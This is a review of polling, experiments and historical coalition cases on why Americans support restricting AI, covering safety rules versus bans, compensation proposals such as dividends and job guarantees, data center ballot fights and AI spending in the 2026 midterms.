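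Fear of job loss may also lead people to act individually rather than politically. In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat to their own jobs with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. If this is common, the theme that ranked first in the MaxDiff test could be one of the harder ones to build a movement around. The researchers think messages about children can mobilize a broader group of people, partly because both parties care about children's safety.

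The people most likely to act may not be those with the strongest grievances, either. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland). Women and people with lower incomes were more concerned than average about the negative effects of AI. Seismic then sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions and picked out the groups that were both worried about AI and inclined toward civic action. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend targeting two of these. People in the first are highly educated, use AI often and fear for their mid-level office jobs. People in the second are fairly affluent and see their own jobs as less vulnerable, but worry about the effect on society and future generations. Because Seismic chose these groups partly for their political activity, the survey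 can't show that worry about AI made them active, but it does suggest that a movement against AI might draw heavily on people who are doing reasonably well.

A message also has to reach people before it can influence them. Weekend Reading, a political newsletter, criticizes campaigns for relying on randomized tests and issue polls because, it says, these cannot predict what will get noticed amid other political news. Survey participants, by contrast, have to read the message, and Battiston and colleagues did not let theirs continue until they had correctly answered questions about the speech.

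Search data give a rough idea of which AI topics attract public attention outside experiments. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low level when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. Searches for regulation picked up only in August 2025, when the news was full of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. That story was about neither jobs nor extinction. People search for many reasons, however, and the researchers call this evidence illustrative.

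## Tests of conditional support: compensation, safeguards and costs

Someone who wants AI restricted may drop the demand if AI companies have to meet safety rules, or if the government promises her a share of the profits. Whichever offer changes her mind is a clue to why she wanted the restriction. Pollsters have compared support for bans with support for safety rules, and have asked whether people would accept falling behind China, but apparently nobody has tested whether people would accept compensation in place of restrictions.

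### Safety rules instead of a ban

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on the institute's June survey, in which likely voters chose between pairs of policies. The table shows the share who preferred a ban to each alternative.

| Ban | Alternative | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% | 60% |
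| AI more powerful than today's | Safety and security rules | 21% | 26% | 18% | 19% |
| New data centers in one's community | Data centers with no AI rules | 57% | 63% | 49% | 59% |
| New data centers in one's community | Data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | 44% | 29% | 41% |

The ban on more powerful AI would last until research proved such systems safe. The safety and security rules would require companies to keep AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. Support for the ban was 42 percentage points lower when the alternative was these rules than when it was no regulation. About two-thirds of the people who had preferred a ban to no regulation therefore gave it up for rules that promised nothing about jobs or money. If they had wanted the ban mainly out of anger about who profits from AI, safety rules should not have satisfied them.

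However, AIPI presented the ban as a safety measure, so it may have appealed mainly to people with safety concerns. Many voters probably also chose it over "no regulation" because it was the only rule offered. AIPI interprets the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition, which seems right.

Support for banning local data centers fell by only 19 points, and the reason is harder to identify. The guardrails in that question could include safety requirements, transparency rules and protections against extreme risks, but also "job protections such as worker retraining or transition support". Some voters may have stopped supporting the ban because the guardrails would make AI safer, and others because they would help workers. AIPI also seems to have asked everyone all its data center questions in a row. Just before choosing between the ban and guardrails, voters had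 preferred guardrails to no rules by 73% to 6%, and some may have stuck with that answer.

Two-thirds of the support for the data center ban survived, compared with one-third for the ban on more powerful AI, probably because rules about AI do nothing about a data center's noise or electricity use. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), a June survey of 1,000 adults, 54% were worried about the health effects of data centers. A local ban is also a poor measure of support for restricting AI, because the company can build somewhere else.

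Mandatory safety rules were more popular than either a ban or no regulation, which suits AIPI's case for regulation. But answers in the same survey depended heavily on the question format. When AIPI asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, 82% agreed. Since 66% chose safety rules over the ban, at least 48% must have given both answers. The two answers are compatible because the rules were supposed to keep AI under control. But when a poll asks only for agreement, many of the people counted as supporters of a halt would accept a less strict policy.

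### Falling behind China and other costs

Most voters still want stricter AI rules when a pollster mentions China. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and the American lead in AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules, and that more Republicans chose the rules than the lead. But a majority in an earlier survey by the same company wanted to keep the lead and slow China's progress. Gallup similarly found that 79% of Americans think it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, yet most prefer to keep rules for safety and security even if development slows.

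The argument about China changes some minds. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people the same question before and after they considered China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. The 14-point rise is probably an upper estimate, because people who are asked the same question again after hearing an argument can easily guess which answer the pollster has in mind.

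Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, asked 2,036 people to weigh several trade-offs in early 2026. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, until its risks are better understood, but that question mentioned no trade-off. When people had to choose between international coordination on AGI and full American control, 49% chose coordination and 41% chose control. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that, in the same survey, support for international cooperation dropped from 47% to 34% if the United States would have to cede control.

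Other drawbacks had little effect on support. Support for verifying that AI is trustworthy was still 86% when Fathom added that this might slow innovation, and support for holding companies accountable was still 87% when it added that this might expose them to lawsuits. People who would welcome slower innovation may still mind foreign governments having a say in American policy. Support for a pause that relies on a treaty is therefore probably much lower than the 83% figure.

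All these costs fall on the country or on AI companies. None of the questions involved a personal sacrifice, such as paying $500 a year or waiting five years longer for a medical treatment that AI might have sped up. In the economic models of AI risk, people weigh that kind of sacrifice against the danger. People who still support restrictions after a warning about China might not support them if they had to pay for them personally.

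### Jobs, prices and certainty

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues tested more directly how the economic effects of AI change people's support for its use. They used the November 2023 survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians that sorted people into groups such as substituters and complementers.

Magistro, Borwein and colleagues' *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* includes a conjoint experiment in which offshoring or generative AI changed both employment and prices. Respondents were at least as sensitive to prices as to jobs in every scenario. They also preferred AI to offshoring, especially if they were Democrats. Cheaper products might therefore reduce opposition to AI as much as saving jobs would. But people who approve of AI in a scenario may still support limits on it. In the team's earlier study of factory automation, lower prices made a company's decision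 seem fairer but didn't change the policies people wanted.

*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) also found, in the same survey, that respondents on average expected AI to raise companies' profits but not to lower prices. Substituters, the largest group at 37.5%, expected higher prices, worse products, lower wages and less hiring. They seem to think companies will keep all the gains, so their belief is closer to elite capture than the group's name suggests.

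Substituters also lean toward taxing and regulating AI and away from retraining, so the people most inclined to curb AI may be among the hardest to win over with help in adapting to it. But respondents could pick only three of ten policies, so a substituter who left out retraining may still have liked it.

Another experiment in the survey comes close to testing a job guarantee. In it, 3,049 of the respondents read about a company adopting generative AI, and the researchers varied the probability that adoption would benefit the company's workforce overall (Hedrih, 2026, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*). ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* reports that when net job gains were certain, women supported adoption almost as much as men did. When the chance was 30%, support averaged 2.63 among women and 2.98 among men on a five-point scale.

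Women also became more supportive of government regulation as the odds for workers got worse, but men's views on regulation hardly changed. So assurances about jobs might weaken women's demand for limits on AI and have little effect on men's. Magistro said in *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) that the gap between women and men seems to be about aversion to uncertainty. If so, women would value a firm guarantee more than a vague promise of the same jobs.

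The experiment still falls well short of testing compensation. It concerned one company's staff, the good news was about the technology's effects rather than government action, and regulation is broader than restriction.

### Money, work or a share of the companies

Polls leave little doubt that Americans want compensation. Fathom found majority support for every workforce policy it tested, from retraining programs (84%) to a public fund that would share the wealth AI generates (71%). In a Verasight poll of 1,690 adults, 69% favored forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to such a fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026). Questions like these mention no drawbacks, so high support is unsurprising.

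In Verasight's survey of 1,000 adults, respondents could choose any number of seven policies. About 40% chose a tax on AI companies and data centers to pay a dividend to all Americans, and 18% chose a strictly enforced ban on using AI. More people evidently want a share of the gains than want a ban. But the dividend's popularity doesn't show that people would accept compensation instead of restriction, because respondents could choose both the dividend and the ban, and the list didn't include a slowdown, which is far less drastic than a ban on use.

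A Harris poll of workers found something similar. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), they don't want to stop AI, and 69% think it can create more opportunity than it eliminates, but they want a plan to share the gains. We would expect this if their support for AI depended on compensation, but also if they would support AI without compensation and still wanted a share of the gains.

Public support for compensation depends on its form. A post by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, reports that 74% of voters supported a tax on AI companies to fund a job creation program, while 59% supported one to fund a universal basic income. Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti, in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, reports that they preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income, and that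 fewer than 30% of any age group liked the idea of being free to pursue their interests instead of working. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that its international respondents also preferred work to a basic income.

If people value work for more than the pay, a cash dividend cannot fully compensate them for losing their jobs. This could explain why workers in an experiment by Anelli and colleagues who watched AI do their own job wanted curbs on the technology but not more redistribution. A credible job guarantee would then reduce support for restriction more than a cash dividend of the same value.

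People give a different answer when the question is about wealth rather than job loss. In a survey by Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies how companies treat the public, 65% said everyone should get a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that most groups' first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. The youngest respondents leaned toward public ownership stakes, share transfers and retraining. That fits the theory that people who doubt future promises prefer compensation that is hard to take back, though Just Capital did not ask respondents for their reasons.

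It is less clear how strongly people hold these views. Fathom calls support for equal access to AI "wide but shallow", because only 36% rated government-built AI infrastructure as very important, compared with 90% for child safety. But this finding is about access to AI rather than income, and someone who cares little about public data centers may care a great deal about a dividend.

### Would people believe the promise?

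A government promise can replace restrictions on AI only if people expect the government to keep it. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 79% of voters were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. This may mean that they would welcome a plan or that they don't expect the government to produce one.

Officials' opinions suggest which promises are realistic. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected county, city and township officials, about 500 in 2022 and another 500 in 2023. A basic income was the only AI policy that most of them rejected, with 58% against (45% strongly) and 24% in favor, while 76% supported retraining. Local officials don't decide on a national basic income, their views may have changed since 2023, and the survey did not measure whether the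 public would trust them. Still, if this opposition is typical of people in office, voters have good reason to doubt that they will ever receive a basic income. Public ownership looks no more likely, since The Next Web expects Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a 50% public stake in the largest AI companies to fail in this Congress.

Retraining is the easier promise to believe because both the public and officials like it, but it may also help workers the least. Ramamurti argues that retraining programs for workers who lost their jobs to trade have a poor record, and that such programs are even less likely to work if AI leaves fewer jobs to retrain for. A worker who accepts this argument may believe that retraining will be provided and still want AI slowed.

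Information alone doesn't seem to reassure people much either. In the November 2023 survey, some respondents learned how generative AI could benefit different types of workers. Borwein and colleagues found that this did not substantially change how those respondents expected AI to affect the economy.

### Lessons from climate policy

Researchers have studied compensation much more thoroughly in climate policy. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) found in a conjoint experiment that adding a job guarantee, a $15 minimum wage or affordable housing made a climate package more popular. By analogy, a pause on AI with job protections would probably be more popular than a pause alone. That would help campaigners, but it would not show that economic grievances make people want a pause, because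 people may support the package for its job protections and not much mind the pause.

Evidence from Canada and Switzerland, which have both returned carbon-tax revenue to the public, is less encouraging. *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2022) found that many people in both countries did not know about the rebates or underestimated them. Telling people how much they received did little to increase support for the tax. An AI dividend could also go unnoticed, particularly if it came as a discount on another bill, as much of the Swiss rebate does.

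A carbon rebate, however, pays people to accept a restriction, whereas an AI dividend would pay them to accept going without one. Rebates have failed to make people like carbon taxes, but we can't infer from this whether a dividend would make people stop supporting a pause on AI. The rebates may have failed only because modest payments seldom change people's minds about a policy they have already judged.

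The losses differ too. A carbon tax raises everybody's fuel costs by a small, visible amount that a rebate can cover in full, whereas AI might cost some people their entire salary and others nothing. A dividend of $1,000 a year would be a windfall for a retired bookkeeper, but a truck driver who has lost his job would find it insultingly small. The dividend would also have to make up for any risk that AI will cause a catastrophe, a kind of risk that a carbon rebate doesn't have to cover.

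### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether promising an AI dividend, basic income or job guarantee lowers support for restricting AI. The trial by Bottan and Preuss measures views on both redistribution and AI regulation, but doesn't offer participants any such compensation. Ehret came closer to comparing people's motives for restricting AI, using a conjoint experiment in several countries to test whether economic or ethical concerns make people want to restrict or prohibit AI systems. A similar design could vary what people get in return for leaving AI unrestricted.

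In the simplest version of the experiment, everyone would read that companies plan to build much more powerful AI. A random half would also read that a tax on AI profits will pay every adult a yearly dividend. Independently of this, a random half would read that no company may release a system until outside experts have found it safe. Everyone would then say whether they support a pause, and the question would give no reason for one. Respondents should know that a pause would delay the dividend, since otherwise they could favor both without weighing one against the other.

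Suppose 60% support a pause when they read about neither offer, 52% when they read only about the dividend and 35% when they read only about the safety checks. The safety checks would then reduce support about three times as much as the dividend, but this wouldn't show that safety matters three times as much as money, because the result depends on the size of the dividend. The experiment should therefore vary the amount, for example from $500 to $20,000 a year. If even $20,000 reduced support less than the safety checks did, that would be strong evidence that safety is the main motive. If $2,000 reduced support as much as the safety checks did, it would be hard to maintain that most supporters of a pause want it because they fear a catastrophe.

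About 3,200 people would be enough to detect a 5-point effect of either offer. If people fear a catastrophe, the theory predicts that the dividend will work less well on those who have not read about safety checks. Testing that prediction would take about 12,500 people, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own random error.

Additional groups would help explain the results. One could get a job guarantee instead of a dividend, to test whether people want work or money. Another could read that the dividend is already law and the first payments have gone out, while a third reads that a future Congress would have to approve it. If only the dividend that is already law reduced support for a pause, distrust of promises would be part of the reason people support one. The researchers should also ask everyone how many jobs they expect AI to eliminate, because offering every adult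 $20,000 a year may convince people that the government expects mass unemployment, which could increase support for a pause.

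## Case evidence: coalitions for restriction and what held or split them

No experiment has offered people compensation in place of restrictions on AI, but employers and governments have made similar offers to movements. Joining a movement also takes time or money, unlike answering a survey. These cases can't isolate a cause, though, because people choose which coalitions to join, they give whatever reasons they think will persuade others, and reporters pay more attention to campaigns that win than to those that fail.

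### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why people with opposite motives often support the same rule. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the ban, and the bootleggers could quietly share some of their profits with those politicians. Yandle argued that regulation tends to last when it has both kinds of supporters.

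The coalition of bootleggers and Baptists for banning Sunday liquor sales holds because both groups need the ban. If the state licensed the bootleggers to open liquor stores, the ban would cost them Sunday sales and they would turn against it, while the Baptists would still support it. A coalition for restricting AI should be similarly fragile if a smaller concession would satisfy some of its members.

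The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's account to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are the heads of AI companies, who might profit from rules that keep out smaller rivals. Andreessen has a commercial interest too, since his firm invests in AI start-ups. Workers who fear for their jobs fit neither role well. They would gain from restriction, as the bootleggers did from the Sunday ban, but job security without restriction might suit them just as well.

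### The Luddites and the movement against nuclear power

The Luddites, who broke machines in England between 1811 and 1816, had different complaints. The stocking makers of Nottinghamshire had used knitting frames for two centuries, and mainly smashed those of employers who cut pay, hired untrained workers or turned out shoddy stockings. According to E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the attacks there died down in early 1812 partly because most employers had agreed to raise pay by as much as two shillings a week, and partly because several thousand soldiers had arrived.

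In Yorkshire, machines were replacing the men who finished woolen cloth, so higher wages could not solve the problem. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January. By the cloth finishers' count, shearing frames in Yorkshire increased from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817.

A pay concession helped end one part of the Luddite movement and force ended the other, but the machines stayed in both places. Because the Luddites could not vote, their defeat is limited evidence about workers today.

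The American movement against nuclear power combined fear of accidents with anger about electricity bills. In 1977, police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site of the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire, but construction continued. A year later, the state's voters voted out a governor who had supported charging customers for the plant before it produced electricity. The legislature banned the charge in 1979. The utility borrowed heavily instead and went bankrupt in 1988. Seabrook's owners eventually opened one reactor and abandoned the other.

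The dispute over who should pay probably did more to limit construction at Seabrook than the sit-in did. Making the company pay instead of its customers turned a profitable project into a ruinous one, so a rule about distributing costs worked as a restriction.

A law's official purpose may reveal little about why people supported it. In 1976, California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The law's supporters included people who feared a meltdown, but only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because it accepted that California's purpose was economic.

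U.S. utilities canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, partly because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and interest rates and building costs soared. Some of this happened before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the protest movement may not have been the main cause, even though it got much of what it wanted.

### The Senate vote on state AI laws

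In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Its opponents included 17 Republican governors who objected to losing power to Washington, 40 attorneys general from both parties, unions, child-safety groups, musicians, AI safety groups and Steve Bannon, a populist former adviser to President Trump.

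A concession nearly split the coalition against the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed to a version that would last five years and exempt state laws protecting children and artists. Advocates objected that the exemptions were too weak, and within about a day she abandoned the deal and backed the amendment to remove the moratorium. The coalition may have held together only because the people who stood to benefit from the concession didn't trust it.

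The senators agreed less than the lopsided result suggests. Even Ted Cruz, who had championed the provision, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. The coalition wanted to keep the states' power to regulate AI rather than to slow AI development, and some members would probably have opposed a pause.

The victory did not last. In December 2025, Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*).

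### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely, as well as "strong public buy-in". The signatories included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and again Bannon.

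The introduction to the statement listed economic obsolescence and loss of freedom alongside extinction, so people could sign for different reasons. The two conditions for lifting the prohibition cover safety and consent, but not how to divide the gains. If scientists came to consider superintelligence safe, someone who signed only out of fear of extinction would have no reason to keep the prohibition, while someone who signed out of fear for workers might still object.

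This disagreement has not come up, because the conditions are far from being met. Signing also required little of most people. The statement is weak evidence that people on the left and right could agree on a law, though it is good evidence that they can agree on a sentence.

### Local campaigns against data centers

Campaigns against data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, have attracted many more ordinary people. *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, describes conservative farmers in Michigan, suburban homeowners in Missouri, and teenagers and their parents in Georgia fighting local projects. It presents these fights as the beginnings of a working-class movement against technology billionaires, with a moratorium on construction as its first demand.

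Voters had rarely had a direct say on AI policy before November 2026, when 41 local measures on data centers were on the ballot. The industry lost 40 of them, and its one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some Ohio towns banned data centers outright, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

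The voters' reasons are less clear than the results, because press accounts differ and each outlet may have focused on voters who fit its own views. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), an article in the left-wing Intercept, describes a fight against "tech oligarchs". *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), a Fox Business report, emphasizes electricity costs and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) points to utility bills, pollution and years of work by Black environmental organizers.

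Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land, noise and the local grid, none of which are about what AI does once the data center is running. That fits AIPI's finding that most supporters of a local ban would still choose the ban over an alternative that included rules on AI.

Some of the anger is clearly about unfair distribution, though. Texas exempts data centers from its sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural Texans saw the same people who were closing their schools give billions to data centers. "Data centers felt like kicking rural Texas while they were down," he said. His complaint concerns taxes, not the profits of AI.

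Two Texas Democrats who won in November offered different remedies. James Talarico, the senator-elect, wants to end the tax exemption, which would change who pays but let construction continue. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Either remedy might satisfy a voter with Rodriguez's complaint.

Local bans on new data centers do little to slow AI development, but statewide bans could do more. In a Bowling Green State University poll cited by Trapnell, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban, and Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine want to pause construction. If enough states paused construction, people who care mainly about their electricity bills could end up restricting AI without intending to.

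### The September 2026 calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). By September, some of their bosses were asking for a slowdown. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes the most detailed plan, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Leading companies would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices and laptops, and would coordinate a slowdown with help from democratic governments. Those governments would also try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported pacing development, and both companies committed to letting the evaluators in. Other technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that they could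 not keep their own systems safe.

Two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown, Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026) found that Congress was in no hurry to act either.

The executives were also poor partners for the populists who might have backed them. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* reports that critics on the right object to the power of "a tiny and unaccountable elite", which presumably includes these executives. Humans First, a group that says it represents Trump's base, has wanted tighter control of AI, but Axios's *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) cites people familiar with the administration who say the group has no influence in the White House. On the left, Understanding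 AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* notes that some opponents of AI dismiss talk of extinction as industry hype.

Labor groups have had a different aim. Understanding AI describes taxi drivers and Hollywood actors trying to stop AI from taking their jobs. The measures Huamani describes from Amodei's plan would make AI safer, but they would not keep a taxi driver from losing work to a safe self-driving car.

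It is hard to tell whether the executives are Baptists or bootleggers, in Yandle's terms, because their public statements would be much the same in either case. They may sincerely fear a catastrophe, and a coordinated slowdown might also protect their lead over smaller competitors.

### AI in the midterm elections

AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats this cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites a different tracker's total of $72.3 million and sorts the groups by what they want.

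| Groups | Main backers | Aim | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Lost close races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, won one in Florida and several safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic | Binding safety rules | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |
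| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Democratic donors, teachers' unions and technology workers | Making AI money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

By Gage's figures, groups that wanted more regulation outspent groups that wanted less, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Anthropic alone gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. This spending makes it hard to conclude that public anger beat the industry's money. Molly White, who tracks the spending, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

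Party explains the results better than AI money does. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and most of the candidates the populist groups opposed were Republicans. In Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future backed the Democrat and Public First backed the Republican, the Democrat won by about 5 points. In South Carolina, where Leading the Future's side had backed the Republican, the Democrat won by about 4. One exception among the populist groups' successes was the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

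The most expensive contest is just as hard to interpret. In June's Democratic primary for a House seat in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, an author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and supports a moratorium on data centers. Because both candidates had backed the law, voters could not have rejected AI regulation by choosing between them.

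Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger about data centers helped the Democrats win. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, are more cautious. They cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more said the same of corruption and the cost of living. A few months earlier, few voters in The Argument's poll had named AI as a top issue. Opinion may have changed, but it is also much easier to agree that something was a factor than to choose it over everything else. Because the question combined AI with data centers, some of the 56% may have been concerned only about their electricity bills.

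The elections provide even less evidence about which complaints persuade people. According to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a forum post from before the election, most advertisements by AI-funded groups discussed health care, the cost of living and corruption without mentioning AI.

### Concessions that could split a coalition

Most people in these coalitions want something that the government or the companies could provide without stopping the development of more powerful AI.

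| Member | Concession that might be enough | Would development continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbors of a data center | Cheaper electricity, or a site somewhere else | Yes |
| Workers and unions | Job guarantees, retraining or limits on AI in the workplace | Yes |
| People angry about who profits | Taxes or a public share of the companies | Yes |
| People who want AI tested | Mandatory tests and outside evaluators | Yes, if the systems pass |
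| People who want no superintelligence at all | None short of a ban | No |

Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract that stops studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from forcing writers to use it. They then went back to work, and AI companies kept developing better systems. The union had never asked for a pause in AI development, so it did not desert a coalition by settling. But a movement that counts such workers as supporters of restriction may lose them when they get a good contract.

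Public ownership could remove a reason to support restriction and also give the government a reason to oppose it. A government that owned half of an AI company would lose money by slowing it down. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues in ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* that giving the government shares in AI companies would backfire.

Members who join a coalition over safety may leave just as readily. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, many Americans joined a movement against nuclear testing because they feared radioactive fallout. A 1963 treaty moved American, British and Soviet tests underground, which largely dealt with the fallout but not the danger of nuclear war. Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes how public concern about nuclear weapons then faded. The United States conducted more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

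Rules on testing AI could have a similar effect. Public First wants safeguards rather than a halt, so a strong testing law would give it most of what it has asked for. Many voters seem to agree, since most supporters of a ban on more powerful AI in AIPI's survey dropped it in favor of safety rules. People who think no test could show a superintelligence to be safe would stay in the coalition, but there may be few of them.

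Safety members therefore have reason to leave once they win a testing law, and distributive members once they win a job guarantee. Because a testing law wouldn't help a truck driver who expects to lose his job, nor a job guarantee someone who expects to die, whichever group gets its concession first may leave the other without enough allies.

### The dispute over populist alliances

Campaigners who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether to seek allies who are angry about jobs and billionaires. One argument for doing so is that their own movement is small. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the largest AI safety protest, which drew about 300 people, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data center.

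The comparison is not quite fair, because signing a petition takes less effort than going to a protest, and a town council can cancel a building project but not the development of AI. The 300 protesters may have cared more and had less chance of success. The safety movement has also hardly tried to recruit people. According to another post, *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, almost no major safety organization has worked on activism or coalitions, so it is hard to know whether appeals to safety have failed or few people have heard them.

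Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance could lead people to take extinction seriously. "These are the things that people are feeling right now," the organizer Alex McCoy told Transformer. Trippenbach and colleagues made a similar argument after their message tests. A reader commenting on the article objected that unemployment is a governance problem, not a safety problem, so the unemployed have no special claim to a place in the safety movement. That may be right as a definition, but a movement's supporters can define safety differently as long as they support the same policy.

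In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht doubts that they would. He agrees that most support for regulating AI does not come from fear of losing control of it, and that a mass movement would have to draw on job fears, environmentalism, inequality and dislike of technology. But its message would have to suit those supporters. A movement that wins by opposing data centers, for example, may get rules on water use and nothing on dangerous systems. Leicht does not oppose all restriction, and told ChinaTalk that a coordinated slowdown might work, though a pause wouldn't.

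One answer to Leicht is that populist movements can survive a change in their demands. Many Brexit voters, for example, first rallied around leaving the European Union and later around immigration. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* adds that populist anger is growing whatever safety advocates do, so advocates should accept some uncomfortable allies and try to influence where it leads. Neither answer addresses Leicht's main worry, because a movement can stay together while dropping the one demand that safety advocates care about.

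That danger seems greatest with people who mainly object to elite capture. According to Gage, the populist groups in the midterms believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. If so, they might accept superintelligence under public ownership. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who sees a deeper hostility in which people regard AI as "an elite political project to be resisted" however useful it is. The post expresses doubt that most people hold this worldview.

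The other fear is that AI will become a partisan issue. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that a message about jobs suits Democrats, who can accuse Republicans of selling out workers to technology companies. Republicans would find it harder to use because they need to keep both populists and technology investors on their side. In polls, however, majorities of both parties fear job losses, and City Journal, a conservative magazine that wants AI to spread quickly, agrees that AI does not divide the country along the usual lines. Jobs may divide politicians more than voters. Public First tried to prevent a partisan split by backing candidates from both parties, but most of its Republicans lost, which leaves fewer Republicans in Congress with a reason to support safety rules.

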